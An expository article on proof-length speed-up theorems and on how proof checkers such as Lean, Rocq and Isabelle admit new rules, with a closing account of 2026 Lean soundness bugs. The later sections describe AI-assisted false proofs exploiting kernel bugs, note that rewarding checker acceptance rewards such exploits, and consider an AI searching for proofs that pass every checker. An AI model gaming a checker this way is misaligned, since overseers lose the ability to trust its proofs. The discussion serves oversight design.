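|---|---|---|---|
| ACA0 | PA | all arithmetic sentences | tower |
| NBG | ZF | all sentences about sets | tower |
| IΣ₁ | PRA | Π2 | tower |
| WKL0 | RCA0 | "every set X meets an arithmetic condition" | polynomial |
| WKL0 with Ramsey's theorem for pairs | RCA0 | a class that includes all Π2 sentences | polynomial |
| RCA0* with Ramsey's theorem for pairs | RCA0* | "there is an m with a checkable property" | tower |
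| PA with a truth predicate | PA | all arithmetic sentences | polynomial |
| The same with "internal induction" | PA | all arithmetic sentences | tower |

The tower for ACA0 comes from sentences about the lengths of proofs. Let Con(PA, n) be the sentence "no PA-proof of 0 = 1 has n symbols or fewer". Unlike the full consistency statement, each Con(PA, n) is provable in PA, since it concerns only finitely many texts. *On the length of proofs of finitistic consistency statements* (Pudlák, 1986) shows that these proofs need at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. Harvey Friedman had found a lower bound of this kind in 1979.

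The proof is a finite version of Gödel's argument and uses a sentence meaning "This sentence has no PA-proof of n symbols or fewer". If the sentence had such a proof, PA would also have a short proof that such a proof exists. That would refute the sentence and make PA inconsistent. The sentence's shortest proof therefore has more than n symbols. But the sentence follows easily from Con(PA, m), where m is not much larger than n, so any proof of Con(PA, m) must be long too.

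Some of these sentences have far shorter proofs in ACA0, which can use truth records. A truth record is a set that contains exactly the true PA sentences up to some level of complexity. Let J(n) mean "there is a truth record of level n".

- If J(n) is true, so is Con(PA, n). Every line of a proof with n symbols or fewer is simple enough for the truth record to cover. The axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, so the proof cannot end in 0 = 1.
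- J(0) is true, and J(n) implies J(n + 1). ACA0 cannot conclude that J is true of every number, because it has no induction axiom for J.
- However, J meets the conditions that Start and Step imposed on P. The argument with P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on therefore gives a short proof of J(t(n)), and so of Con(PA, t(n)).

The size of the ACA0 proof is polynomial in n, but any PA-proof has at least t(n)^ε symbols. Pakhomov and Daoud credit Pudlák with this result and the corresponding one for NBG and ZF in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (2026). For NBG, Pudlák used an unpublished lemma by Robert Solovay. In 1990 Solovay also proved a matching upper bound. Removing classes from a proof of size n gives a proof whose size is at most an exponential tower of height proportional to the square root of n.

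Removing weak König's lemma from a proof lengthens it only polynomially, as Petr Hájek and Jeremy Avigad showed in the 1990s. We translate each line into a statement of RCA0 about what would be true if we added a suitable path through a tree. This technique, called forcing, describes the path by its possible finite beginnings, without specifying exactly which path it is. The translation of each axiom of WKL0 has a short proof, so each line of the original becomes a short block of lines.

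No line-by-line translation of this kind can exist for ACA0 and PA. ACA0 has a finite axiomatisation, so the translation would need only finitely many axioms of PA. PA can prove the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms. With the translation, PA could then prove that ACA0 is consistent, and therefore that PA itself is, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Small changes to either theory can greatly change how much longer proofs become. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues extended Avigad's technique to Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colours, and found that the theorem gives only polynomial speed-up over RCA0. Over the weaker RCA0*, it gives tower-sized speed-up, even for sentences that only state that a number with some checkable property exists. *Largeness notions and polytime translation for ∀Σ⁰₃-consequences of RT²₂* (2026) extends the polynomial result over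 RCA0 to more complex sentences.

How much a truth predicate shortens proofs depends just as much on the axioms that come with it. Enayat, Łełyk and Wcisło (2019), in *Truth and Feasible Reducibility*, give a polynomial-time procedure that removes the predicate from proofs of arithmetic sentences, provided that PA's induction axioms don't mention truth. This answered a question Enayat had posed in 2012. Internal induction is a single axiom stating, by means of the truth predicate, that induction holds for every formula of PA. Adding it leaves the theory conservative over PA, but Martin Fischer showed that the resulting theory has tower-sized speed-up over PA. With this axiom, the theory can state and prove that all of PA's axioms are true, so the argument with J works again.

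The result for IΣ₁ also affects the use of WKL0 in Hilbert's programme. A known function converts any WKL0 proof of a Π2 sentence into a PRA proof, but the output can be as large as a tower of exponentials. This growth comes from the move from IΣ₁ to PRA, which removes induction for statements with an unbounded "there is". Removing infinite trees makes the proof only polynomially longer. Daoud and Pakhomov (2025), in *Speedup for Presburger Arithmetic*, credit the speed-up of IΣ₁ over PRA to Aleksandar Ignjatović. An overseer who worries about infinite sets may therefore be mistaken about what makes the PRA proofs so long.

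Two theories with the same language and the same theorems can also have very different proof lengths. One can axiomatise Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the numbers with addition but without multiplication, either with induction or by replacing induction with an axiom for each prime p. That axiom states that every number leaves one of the remainders 0, 1, …, p − 1 on division by p. Pakhomov and Daoud consider the sentence "every x can be divided with remainder by every positive y up to 2^(2^n)". The proof by induction has a size polynomial in n. A proof from the other axioms must use the axiom for some prime above 2^(2^n − 1), which lists all the remainders. For n = 6, this axiom has more than 9 billion billion symbols. The speed-up is at least doubly and at most triply exponential, so it fits neither of the usual patterns.

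Conservative extensions can even shorten proofs by as much as one likes. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, one can add to PA, for every n, the axiom "no PA-proof of 0 = 1 has f(n) symbols or fewer". PA already proves each of these axioms, so the extension has no new theorems. But each axiom has a one-line proof in the extension, while its shortest proof in PA has at least about f(n)^ε symbols. An overseer therefore cannot infer anything about the size of B-proofs from a proof that E is conservative over B.

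If the growth is polynomial, an overseer can reasonably ask the AI system for the B-proof itself and stop trusting the conservativity theorem. With tower-sized growth, such a demand would rule out some correct and easily checkable work, so the overseer has to rely on the theorem or on some other reason to believe the conclusion. (No source seems to draw this conclusion for AI provers, but it follows directly from the bounds.)

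### New axioms

If the extension is conservative, the length of the B-proofs has a computable bound. A program can list all the E-proofs of up to n symbols whose conclusions are in B's language, search for a B-proof of each conclusion, and report the length of the longest one. Every search ends because conservativity guarantees that each conclusion has a B-proof.

Without conservativity there may be no computable bound on how much longer proofs become, even for the sentences that B does prove. Gödel announced the first result of this kind in 1936. He claimed that for any computable function f, some theorems of arithmetic have proofs of k lines in a stronger system that also quantifies over sets of numbers, but no proof of f(k) lines or fewer in arithmetic itself. Cavagnetto notes in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture* that Gödel gave no proof. Rohit Parikh, Jan Krajíček and Samuel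 Buss later supplied proofs.

In 1971 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved a very general version. Let B be a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise, and let S be a sentence that B does not prove. Suppose some computable function f bounded the growth, so that every theorem of B with a proof of size n from B and S had a proof of size f(n) or less from B alone. We could then decide whether any given sentence C follows from B and "not S":

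- C follows from B and "not S" exactly when B proves "S or C".
- If S is an axiom, "S or C" has a very short proof, because it follows from S. Let n be the size of this proof.
- If B proves "S or C" at all, it has a B-proof of size f(n) or less. A program can compute f(n) and check every text up to that size.

But adding "not S" to B gives a consistent theory that contains arithmetic, and no program can decide what such a theory proves. So f cannot exist. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) describes a machine-checked version of this theorem.

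If B proves S, adding S as an axiom therefore shortens proofs by at most a fixed number of symbols, because we can paste the proof of S in front of any argument that uses it. If B does not prove S, no computable function bounds the saving. Shipman (2020), in *On lengths of proofs*, points out this dichotomy for theories with finitely many axioms. The conservative extensions above don't conflict with this. Some add new symbols or infinitely many axioms. Others, such as WKL0 over RCA0, are conservative only for a class of sentences, and the bounds in the table apply only within that class.

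The sentences "S or C" are artificial, but adding the consistency of PA as an axiom also shortens proofs of more recognisable sentences. One example is "no PA-proof of 0 = 1 has f(n) symbols or fewer", where f is any increasing function that PA proves is defined for all inputs, with the technical condition that its values are easy to verify. This sentence follows immediately from the added axiom that no PA-proof of 0 = 1 exists, so the length of its proof is proportional to the number of digits in n. A proof in PA alone needs at least f(n)^δ symbols, for some fixed δ greater than 0.

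A proof that PA proves a sentence can also be much shorter than a proof of the sentence itself. Solovay (2007), in *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up*, made this point when Rob Arthan asked whether reflection principles could speed up proof assistants. For any function f that PA proves is defined for all inputs, PA has a theorem C whose smallest proof is larger than f(n), where n is the size of the smallest proof of "PA proves C". Solovay measures the size of a proof by the number that encodes it. An automated overseer that has established only "B proves C" may therefore still need a far longer proof to establish C itself.

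Pudlák finds such results discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain why a famous problem is hard. For example, P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems with easily checkable solutions have no efficient algorithm. Even if we showed that it has no proof of manageable size in set theory, it might still have a short proof once we add the plausible axiom that set theory is consistent.

### Boolos's curious inference

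The philosopher George Boolos gave a striking example of speed-up in *A Curious Inference* (1987). It involves no statements about proofs. The variables range over objects that we can think of as the positive whole numbers, and x + 1 means the successor of x. There are five premises:

1. f(n, 1) = 2, for every n.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2, for every x.
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)), for every n and x.
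4. D(1).
5. For every x, if D(x) then D(x + 1).

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)).

We can see how fast f grows from its first few rows. The premises make f(1, x) equal to 2x, f(2, x) equal to 2^x, and f(3, x) equal to a tower of x 2s. In the fourth row, f(4, 3) is 65,536 and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s. The value of f(5, 5) is far larger than f(4, 4).

If D is true of 1 and stays true whenever we add 1, then it is obviously true of f(5, 5). But the premises contain no induction axiom, so in first-order logic, which quantifies only over objects, we cannot conclude that D is true of every number. We have to reach f(5, 5) by applying premise 5. As with Start and Step, a proof without lemmas must contain an instance of premise 5 for every number below f(5, 5).

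Lemmas don't shorten the first-order proof enough to make it practical. If a first-order proof with lemmas had m symbols, cut elimination would turn it into a lemma-free proof no larger than a tower of 2s whose height is roughly proportional to m. But f(5, 5) is a tower of 2s with a height vastly greater than f(4, 4), so even with lemmas, a first-order proof would need more symbols than a tower of 65,536 2s. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that the useful lemma quantifies over properties, which first-order logic cannot do.

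The proof takes less than a page in second-order logic, which can quantify over sets of objects. A set is inductive if it contains 1, and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of objects that belong to every inductive set.

- N is itself inductive, so 5 is in N.
- Let M be the set of all n such that f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. We will show that M is inductive.
- To see that 1 is in M, consider the set of all x for which f(1, x) is in N. It contains 1, because f(1, 1) = 2. If it contains x, it contains x + 1, because f(1, x + 1) is f(1, x) + 2. So this set is inductive, and everything in N belongs to it.
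- Now suppose n is in M, and consider the set of all x for which f(n + 1, x) is in N. It contains 1, because f(n + 1, 1) = 2. If it contains x, then f(n + 1, x) is in N. Since n is in M, f(n, f(n + 1, x)) is in N too, and by premise 3 this is f(n + 1, x + 1). So this set is also inductive, everything in N belongs to it, and n + 1 is in M.
- M is therefore inductive, so it contains everything in N, including 5. It follows that f(5, 5) is in N.
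- Premises 4 and 5 state that the things with property D form an inductive set. Since f(5, 5) is in N, it has property D.

Second-order logic is conservative here, meaning that it proves no first-order conclusion that first-order logic cannot prove, because we can interpret its set variables in any first-order model by letting them range over all sets of objects. The proof uses a stronger comprehension axiom than ACA0 does, because the definition of N quantifies over all sets, including N. The problem would be trivial for a PA checker that accepted induction for conditions mentioning D, since induction would show that D is true of every positive number, including f(5, 5). The gap in proof length appears only because the first-order checker lacks the concept of being reachable from 1.

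Computers can now find most of the short proof. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave the problem to automated provers for higher-order logic. The researchers had to supply suitable shorthand notations by hand, but the provers found the necessary lemmas. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* reports that the provers need only one definition, that of an inductive property, to finish in milliseconds. Choosing the concept was therefore the hard part of the automation, and it would also be an AI prover's most valuable contribution in such a case.

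### Do such gaps occur in ordinary mathematics?

All of these bounds describe the worst case, and few mathematicians outside logic would want to prove the sentences that achieve them, such as Con(PA, n). Pudlák acknowledges that logicians can prove strong lower bounds only for artificial statements, or for natural statements in very weak systems.

Mathematicians use lemmas constantly. *Explosion and Cut required* (Tait, 2022) quotes a discussion that includes Friedman's example, a common proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The proof counts how many times 2 divides a number, and uses the lemma that the count for a product is the sum of the counts for its factors. If 2n² = m², then the count for the left side is odd and the count for the right side is even, which is impossible. There is no reason to think that avoiding the lemma would require an astronomically long argument.

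Friedman regards finding familiar theorems whose lemma-free proofs are provably enormous as the really interesting open problem. He suggests that it would be easier to find familiar proofs that become enormous under every known method of removing lemmas. This would show less, because an entirely different short proof might exist. For example, the proof of the finite Ramsey theorem by infinite colourings looks hard to translate, but the theorem also has a short direct proof that uses no infinite sets.

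In the same discussion, Curtis Franks warns against applying cut elimination to mathematics too simply. Gentzen's theorem covers pure logic, but in a theory with axioms, such as PA, one can remove many cuts while some that involve the axioms have to stay. Franks also doubts that the procedure reveals much about mathematical practice, since the proofs it produces give a very different kind of insight from the ones mathematicians write.

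The Paris–Harrington principle is closer to ordinary mathematics. It strengthens the finite Ramsey theorem by requiring the size of the one-coloured set to be at least its smallest member. PA cannot prove the principle in general, but much weaker theories can prove each particular case. Freund (2017) shows in *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle* that cases about colourings of n-element sets have short, natural proofs using induction for formulas of a certain complexity, which depends on n. If induction is allowed only for slightly simpler formulas, some cases have only extremely long proofs. These cases are concrete statements about finite colourings, although hardly anyone encounters them outside the study of unprovability.

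Speed-up also matters to mathematical instrumentalism, the view that infinitary mathematics is only a tool for deriving statements that we understand in more basic terms. *On Mathematical Instrumentalism* (Patrick Caldon and Aleksandar Ignjatović, 2005) contrasts the enormous speed-up of IΣ₁ over PRA with the merely polynomial speed-up over IΣ₁ of several theories that formalise powerful mathematical principles. This suggests that an instrumentalist who trusts only PRA can save a huge amount of work by using IΣ₁, but may never be able to write down the PRA proofs that it is supposed to replace. If they trust IΣ₁ as well, they can recover the proofs that the other theories replace, but those theories save much less work. Even a polynomial speed-up can be useful, and a shorter proof may be easier to find as well as to check.

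There is very little evidence on how much longer AI-generated proofs become without the added concepts. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, suggest that such proofs are harder to compress than long human ones. People can usually summarise a long human proof as a hierarchy of lemmas and main ideas, but Yu and Jia argue that automated provers often produce steps with little visible structure. They cite the speed-up theorems and call it "plausible" that AI provers are producing proofs that can hardly be shortened.

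The theorems concern the shortest proof of a sentence in a given theory, so they don't imply that a long proof found by a prover can't be shortened. Finding a long proof is no evidence that a short one doesn't exist. The theorems also show that a richer theory can sometimes shorten proofs enormously, which is a reason to look for better concepts before concluding that a proof is incompressible. Yu and Jia point out that removing a step from a machine-checked proof may make it invalid, but this is equally true of formal proofs written by people.

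Their examples also give little indication of how much longer AI-generated proofs become without the added concepts. One is the calculation of S(5), a number in combinatorics, which required a 2-petabyte certificate. They mention that a compressed version takes up about 70 gigabytes, nearly 30,000 times less. The certificate came from an exhaustive computer search, not a language model. Another example is the Kepler conjecture, where formalising a human proof turned a few hundred pages of argument into hundreds of millions of basic inferences.

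Testing the conjecture would require a collection of AI-generated proofs and a program that finds repeated patterns and turns them into lemmas or definitions. One could then compare how much the program shortens these proofs with how much it shortens human proofs of similar theorems. Yu and Jia give no such measurements. If the AI proofs shrank less, that could still be because the program lacked the right concepts, as the provers did with Boolos's inference until someone defined "inductive" for them.

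## Checkers that accept new rules, and errors in admitting them

A checker that contains only B's axioms can often use an E-proof without expanding it into a B-proof. The four usual methods are constructing E's objects inside B, translating the proof by machine, proving a new rule correct and then running it as a program, and accepting E's axioms while keeping a record of them. They differ in how much computing they take and how much a reader has to trust.

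### Building the new objects inside the base theory

Suppose a prover working in PA needs negative numbers. It can define an integer as a pair of natural numbers, where (a, b) stands for a − b, instead of adding axioms for the integers. PA can encode a pair as a single number.

- Treat (a, b) and (c, d) as the same integer if a + d = c + b.
- Define their sum as (a + c, b + d) and their product as (a · c + b · d, a · d + b · c).
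- Prove in PA every axiom that the prover wanted to assume, such as x · y = y · x.
- Read each later sentence about integers as a sentence about pairs.

A proof about integers then becomes a PA proof with some definitions. Logicians call this an interpretation of the new theory in the old one. It requires a fixed number of preliminary proofs and makes each line modestly longer. If the conclusion is about natural numbers, the trusted base stays the same, but the proof needs a last step that links each number n with the pair (n, 0).

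Whether this works depends on the checker. In Lean, one can define a set of numbers as a function that assigns a proposition to each number, and ACA0's comprehension and induction axioms then become short theorems. PA cannot interpret ACA0, for the same reason that no line-by-line translation from ACA0 to PA exists. PA can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity, so it can imitate the sets those formulas define. But comprehension uses these sets to define more complex ones, which the imitation doesn't cover.

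### Translating the proof by machine

An overseer can also write a translator from E-proofs to B-proofs, prove once that its output is always a valid B-proof of the same conclusion, and run it on the AI system's proof. As with Sieg's conversion of WKL0 proofs, a B-checker can then check the output, so the overseer doesn't have to trust the translator. The correctness proof is still useful because, without it, the overseer might discover a fault in the translator only after running it for several days.

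However, the overseer has to check the full length of the B-proof. Removing weak König's lemma from a WKL0 proof lengthens it polynomially, but removing sets from an ACA0 proof can lengthen it by a tower of exponentials. Storage is less of a problem than time. In the HOL family, a derived rule is a program that calls the kernel's basic rules one after another. The system can discard each intermediate theorem once no remaining step uses it, but the kernel still has to carry out every step.

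When the output would be too long to produce, an automated overseer again needs a reflection principle to infer C from "B proves C".

### Proving a rule sound and then running it

Proof by computation replaces many proof steps with one run of a program that has been proved correct. For example, a proof that a sum of 1,000 variables keeps its value when their order is reversed takes 499,500 steps if each step swaps two neighbours. If each step also restates the whole sum, the proof writes out about 500 million variables. A program proved correct can establish the same result in one run.

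1. Represent sums as data, and define a function value(s, v), which gives the number that the sum s denotes when v assigns numbers to the variables.
2. Write a program same(s, t) that lists the variables in s and in t, sorts both lists, and returns "true" if they match.
3. Prove once that if same(s, t) is true, then value(s, v) = value(t, v) for every v.
4. For a particular pair of sums, let the checker run the program, and apply the theorem to the answer.

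Sorting two lists of 1,000 items takes roughly 20,000 comparisons. The proof needs only the two sums and a reference to the theorem.

Step 3 doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the function in step 1 gives a meaning only to sums, and PA can define truth for equations between sums. PA can do the same for other limited classes of sentences. It can also prove that a checker for any finite set of PA's axioms accepts only true sentences, as long as the sentences stay below a fixed complexity. But PA cannot prove that an ACA0 checker accepts only true arithmetic sentences, so an automated PA overseer would have to add this as an axiom. (This application to the two theories is an inference from the results on conservativity and reflection.)

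Milawa, a theorem prover Jared Davis built in the late 2000s, starts with a small proof checker. The user can replace the current checker with a more powerful one after proving, in the current checker, that any theorem the new one accepts also has a proof the original would accept. Davis introduced a series of increasingly powerful checkers this way and never had to expand the later proofs into the first checker's steps.

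Proof by computation can save a lot of time. In *A Performant Prototype Rewriting Primitive for Coq*, Gross, Erbsen and colleagues (2023) tested it on Fiat Cryptography, a tool that generates arithmetic code for cryptography together with proofs that the code is correct. (Coq is the former name of Rocq.) All the major web browsers include code generated by Fiat Cryptography. The tool starts from a general template and rewrites it, equation by equation, for a particular prime number. Each large number occupies several machine words, and the length of the code depends almost entirely on the number of words. The table gives times for the faster of the two general rewriting commands they tried in Coq.

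| Machine words per number | Time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 seconds |
| 2 | 90 seconds |
| 3 | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 70 minutes |
| 5 | 11 hours (extrapolated) |
| 10 | 6,000 years (extrapolated) |
| 17 | over 1,000 times the age of the universe (extrapolated) |

The slower command ran out of memory at four words, after using more than 60 gigabytes. Lean handled one word in just under a minute but hadn't finished two words after four hours. When Gross and his colleagues replaced these commands with a rewriting program they had proved correct in Coq, they could generate 32-bit code for P-521, their largest example, in under four minutes.

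Much of this saving comes from no longer constructing the proofs, which takes longer than checking them. But the proofs also become large. For example, to turn f(f(x)) into g(g(x)) using the equation f(x) = g(x), Coq first rewrites the inner f(x) as g(x), and then f(g(x)) as g(g(x)), so the proof repeats g(x) several times. In a test with many nested variables, the final check took time proportional to the square of the number of variables. It took about a second for 250 variables, and by extrapolation would take 100 seconds for 2,500.

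The trusted base depends on how the program is run. Coq's kernel can run it on a virtual machine or compile it to machine code, and either option adds code that must be correct. Users can also extract the program from Coq and run it as a separate tool, as Gross and colleagues did to get a compiler about 1,000 times faster than the previous one. The kernel then no longer checks individual runs, so users must trust the extraction and the ordinary compiler that follows it. The Morgan-Mullen proof relies on programs run outside Lean's kernel, while the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh project kept its computations inside the kernel.

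### Recording an axiom

The method that takes the least computing, almost none, is to add E's axioms to the checker and list them beside every theorem that depends on them. It works even when E is not conservative over B, but the reader has to trust the axioms, their exact wording, and the program that compiles the list.

One can also state the axiom A as a hypothesis, so that the theorem reads "if A, then C". If A is a single sentence, the two forms are logically equivalent, but the hypothesis is harder to overlook because anyone who uses the theorem later must either prove A or assume it in their own theorem. An axiom appears only when someone asks for the list of axioms the proof uses. This is another reason to treat any axiom that the overseer hasn't approved in advance as a hypothesis.

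### Short proofs that take a long time to check

Even a short proof can take a very long time to check in Lean and Rocq, because their kernels may have to unfold definitions and run functions to decide whether two expressions are the same.

Suppose the function slow(n) always returns 0 but takes 2^n steps to do it, and f(x) = 7 for every x. A one-line proof that f(slow(50)) equals f(slow(51)) can rely on both sides computing to the same value. If the kernel unfolds f first, it immediately gets 7 = 7. If it evaluates the arguments first, it needs over three quadrillion steps.

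But unfolding first can also be the wrong choice. If g takes an extremely long time to run, the quickest way to check that g(1 + 1) equals g(2) is to compare the arguments without unfolding g. No fixed order is best for every proof, so kernels rely on rules of thumb.

Richard Statman proved in 1979 that even in a very simple language of typed functions, no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the time it takes to decide whether two expressions compute to the same result. Running functions simplifies expressions much as cut elimination simplifies proofs, so a proof that lemmas keep short can still take enormously long to check. Kernels often avoid this delay by unfolding only the definitions that a comparison requires.

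Checking is quite fast for ordinary mathematics. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* gives times for checking the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Mathlib comes to 5.9 gigabytes and 112.1 million lines when exported as plain data. Lean's official kernel checks it in 33.7 minutes, and nano-lean, a checker written in Rust, takes 63 seconds. (The site calculates these times from the number of processor instructions, to make results from different computers comparable.)

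The checker's strategy matters much more in some of the performance tests on Lean Kernel Arena. One 111-kilobyte file takes the official kernel 14 seconds and nano-lean about a millisecond. Another takes the official kernel 14.5 seconds, nano-lean 2.6 seconds, and a checker called kefir about 3 milliseconds. An overseer who sets a time limit may therefore reject even a short, valid proof because of the checker's strategy.

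According to the release notes for version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026), Lean's kernel used to be able to check some deeply nested proofs on one computer but not on another, because the nesting limit depended on the available stack memory, which varied between platforms. The limit is now a setting that users can raise.

### A contradiction from definitions in Isabelle/HOL

Each of these methods assumes that the checker admits only what its designers intended, and mistakes can occur even in the rules for definitions. Isabelle/HOL lets users declare the name and type of a constant before they define it, because one name may have different definitions at different types. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed how this could lead to a contradiction:

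- Declare a truth value c, but don't define it yet.
- Define a type T whose elements correspond to the members of the set {true, c}. Isabelle requires this set to be non-empty, which it is because it contains "true".
- Define c as the statement "T has more than one element".

If c is true, the set has only one member, so T has one element and c is false. If c is false, the set contains both "true" and "false", so T has two elements and c is true.

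These definitions are circular, since T depends on c and c depends on T. Each definition looked acceptable on its own, and Isabelle's circularity check missed the circle because it followed only dependencies between constants, while this circle goes through a type.

Kunčar and Popescu repaired the check by making it follow dependencies through both constants and types. They proved that non-overlapping definitions that pass the new check cannot lead to a contradiction. The proof required a new kind of model, because overloading allows a constant at one type to depend on the same constant at another. Isabelle adopted the change in its 2016 release.

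A consistent definition can still make new statements in the old language provable, as Suppes's definition of e showed. In 2018 Kunčar and Popescu proved that Isabelle/HOL's definitions are also conservative over a basic form of higher-order logic, meaning that they make no new statements in that logic's language provable.

### Lean's soundness bugs in 2026

The problem in Isabelle was a rule that its designers had stated too loosely. The bugs people found in Lean in the summer of 2026 were mostly errors in implementing the intended rules. Several involved metaprograms, programs that run while Lean processes a file. A metaprogram can construct a declaration directly and send it to the kernel, bypassing the checks in Lean's front end.

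A malicious metaprogram that runs in the same process as the kernel can interfere with Lean in simpler ways too. For proofs that might be fraudulent, Lean's developers therefore recommend comparator, a tool that exports the finished proof as plain data, checks it separately, and compares its statement with a trusted copy.

Patrick Hulin found the first of these bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug let a malicious metaprogram get a proof of False past the kernel. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July, which announced the fix, the bug did not affect comparator.

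The next bug was more serious because it also affected comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. The disproof contained no placeholders for missing steps, and Lean accepted it. It exploited a missing check on inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to construct their elements. In certain complicated cases, the kernel did not type-check part of the definition.

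A forum post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of what followed. On 28 July, after the disproof had been public for three days, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version of Lean the same day. They describe the bug as a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

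The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker for Lean, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda performed the check that the official kernel had left out, but it had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's current version had already fixed it. The disproof exploited both bugs. The official kernel failed to inspect one spot, and the disproof placed an expression there that the old nanoda would accept.

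Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, contains twelve changes to make the kernel safer. The Lean project describes five of them as fixes for soundness problems, including the two above, and a sixth as a fix for a possible one. Two of the five problems could get past comparator.

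Even that version contained another kernel bug, which the developers have since fixed. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a false proof that several official versions, from 4.28.0 to 4.33.0, accepted. The kernel kept a record of expressions it had found to be equal. In rare cases, this record made it treat two expressions as equal that a direct comparison would have told apart. Checkers that independently worked out the relevant rules rejected the proof.

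Faults also occur outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof that Lean marked as correct because of a bug in a function for cutting up strings. An audit of the kernel alone would have missed the bug, which affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The security company found it while using GPT-5.6 to test a code-review method.

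A mathematician who writes ordinary Lean code is unlikely to run into the Collatz bug by accident, because the front end catches the faulty definition. The risk is different for AI provers, because training that rewards a system whenever a checker accepts its proof also rewards false proofs that exploit a bug in the checker. No source here shows that this has happened in training, but people have deliberately used AI models to find several of these bugs.

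### Second checkers and axiom audits

*Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a checker by Mario Carneiro, lists three ways to gain confidence in a proof assistant: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. Testing is poor at finding soundness bugs because they tend to occur in situations the developers never considered.

An independent checker helps because a false proof then has to exploit a bug in each program. Lean's developers said in a June 2026 presentation that "disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone." Running a second checker also adds little time if the official kernel takes over half an hour on Mathlib and nano-lean takes only another minute.

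The Collatz case was a fairly hard test of this approach, since the proof got past both programs. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against automated proof, blame "shared architectural blind spots" for nanoda's failure. The developers' account contradicts this, because it identifies two unrelated bugs, one of which nanoda's author had already fixed, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. DeMillo and Lipton's explanation fits Lean4Lean better, because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, and it had the same bug. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that for this reason Lean4Lean is "not really an independent implementation".

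DeMillo and Lipton also object more generally that each checker depends on a compiler, an operating system and other software that somebody has to trust. This is true, but two checkers written by different people in different languages and run on different computers share much less of that software than two copies of the same program. Their developers may still misunderstand the rules in the same way, especially if the only complete statement of those rules is the official kernel's code.

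Second checkers have bugs too. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* describes an earlier case in which nanoda accepted a proof of False. The checker should have derived certain rules itself and compared them with those in the file, but a bug made it compare the file's rules with themselves.

In late 2026 Lean Kernel Arena listed results for 36 checkers, some of which are variants of one another, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine checkers accepted at least one invalid proof. The official kernel gave the right answer every time, but many of the tests come from bugs that people have already found and fixed, so this is weaker evidence against undiscovered bugs than it looks.

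Another 30 tests have no expected answer because they involve unusual cases that, as far as anyone knows, a checker can accept or reject without risking soundness. Disagreement between checkers is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a bug. An overseer who requires every checker to accept a proof will also reject some valid ones. Lean4Lean, for example, accepted none of the invalid proofs but rejected seven of the valid ones.

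It is harder to say how much safety each additional checker provides. If bugs struck at random, the chance of two checkers failing on the same proof would be small. But an AI system can search for a proof that passes all of them, and may have read their code and bug reports. Keeping one checker private would make this harder, though a private checker gets less scrutiny from outsiders. (This is an inference from the Collatz case, and nobody seems to have measured how much it would help.)

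An axiom audit exposes placeholders, unproved results and reliance on compiled programs, all of which a prover can add without exploiting a bug. But the audit is reliable only if the kernel is sound. Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) records a false proof whose list of axioms was empty, so an audit would have found nothing wrong. An audit should therefore follow an independent check, not replace it.

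### Verified checkers

A verified checker comes with a proof that it accepts only valid proofs. Candle, by Oskar Abrahamsson, Kumar and others, is a version of the proof assistant HOL Light with such a proof. The proof covers the machine code that runs, because the verified compiler CakeML produces that code. If Candle's kernel had skipped a necessary check, as Lean's did, the correctness proof would have failed.

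Readers still have to trust HOL4, another proof assistant, which the developers used to check Candle's correctness proof. A bug in HOL4 could have let a mistake through. Readers also have to trust the developers' formal descriptions of HOL's rules and the processor's behaviour, either of which might be wrong. HOL cannot prove its own consistency, so the proof that Candle's theorems are true also relies on an assumption about set theory that goes beyond HOL.

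Candle doesn't check Lean proofs. One would first have to translate them into HOL. HOL is weaker than Lean's theory, so some Lean theorems have no HOL proof.

Lean4Lean is the main attempt to verify a checker for Lean itself. It already works as a checker, and takes 40.3 minutes on Mathlib, about 20% longer than the official kernel. The verification is unfinished. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, the abstract of a January 2026 POPL talk, notes that nobody had yet formalised the proof that Lean's theory is sound. The verification also does not yet cover inductive types, among other parts, which helps explain how Lean4Lean could contain the Collatz bug.

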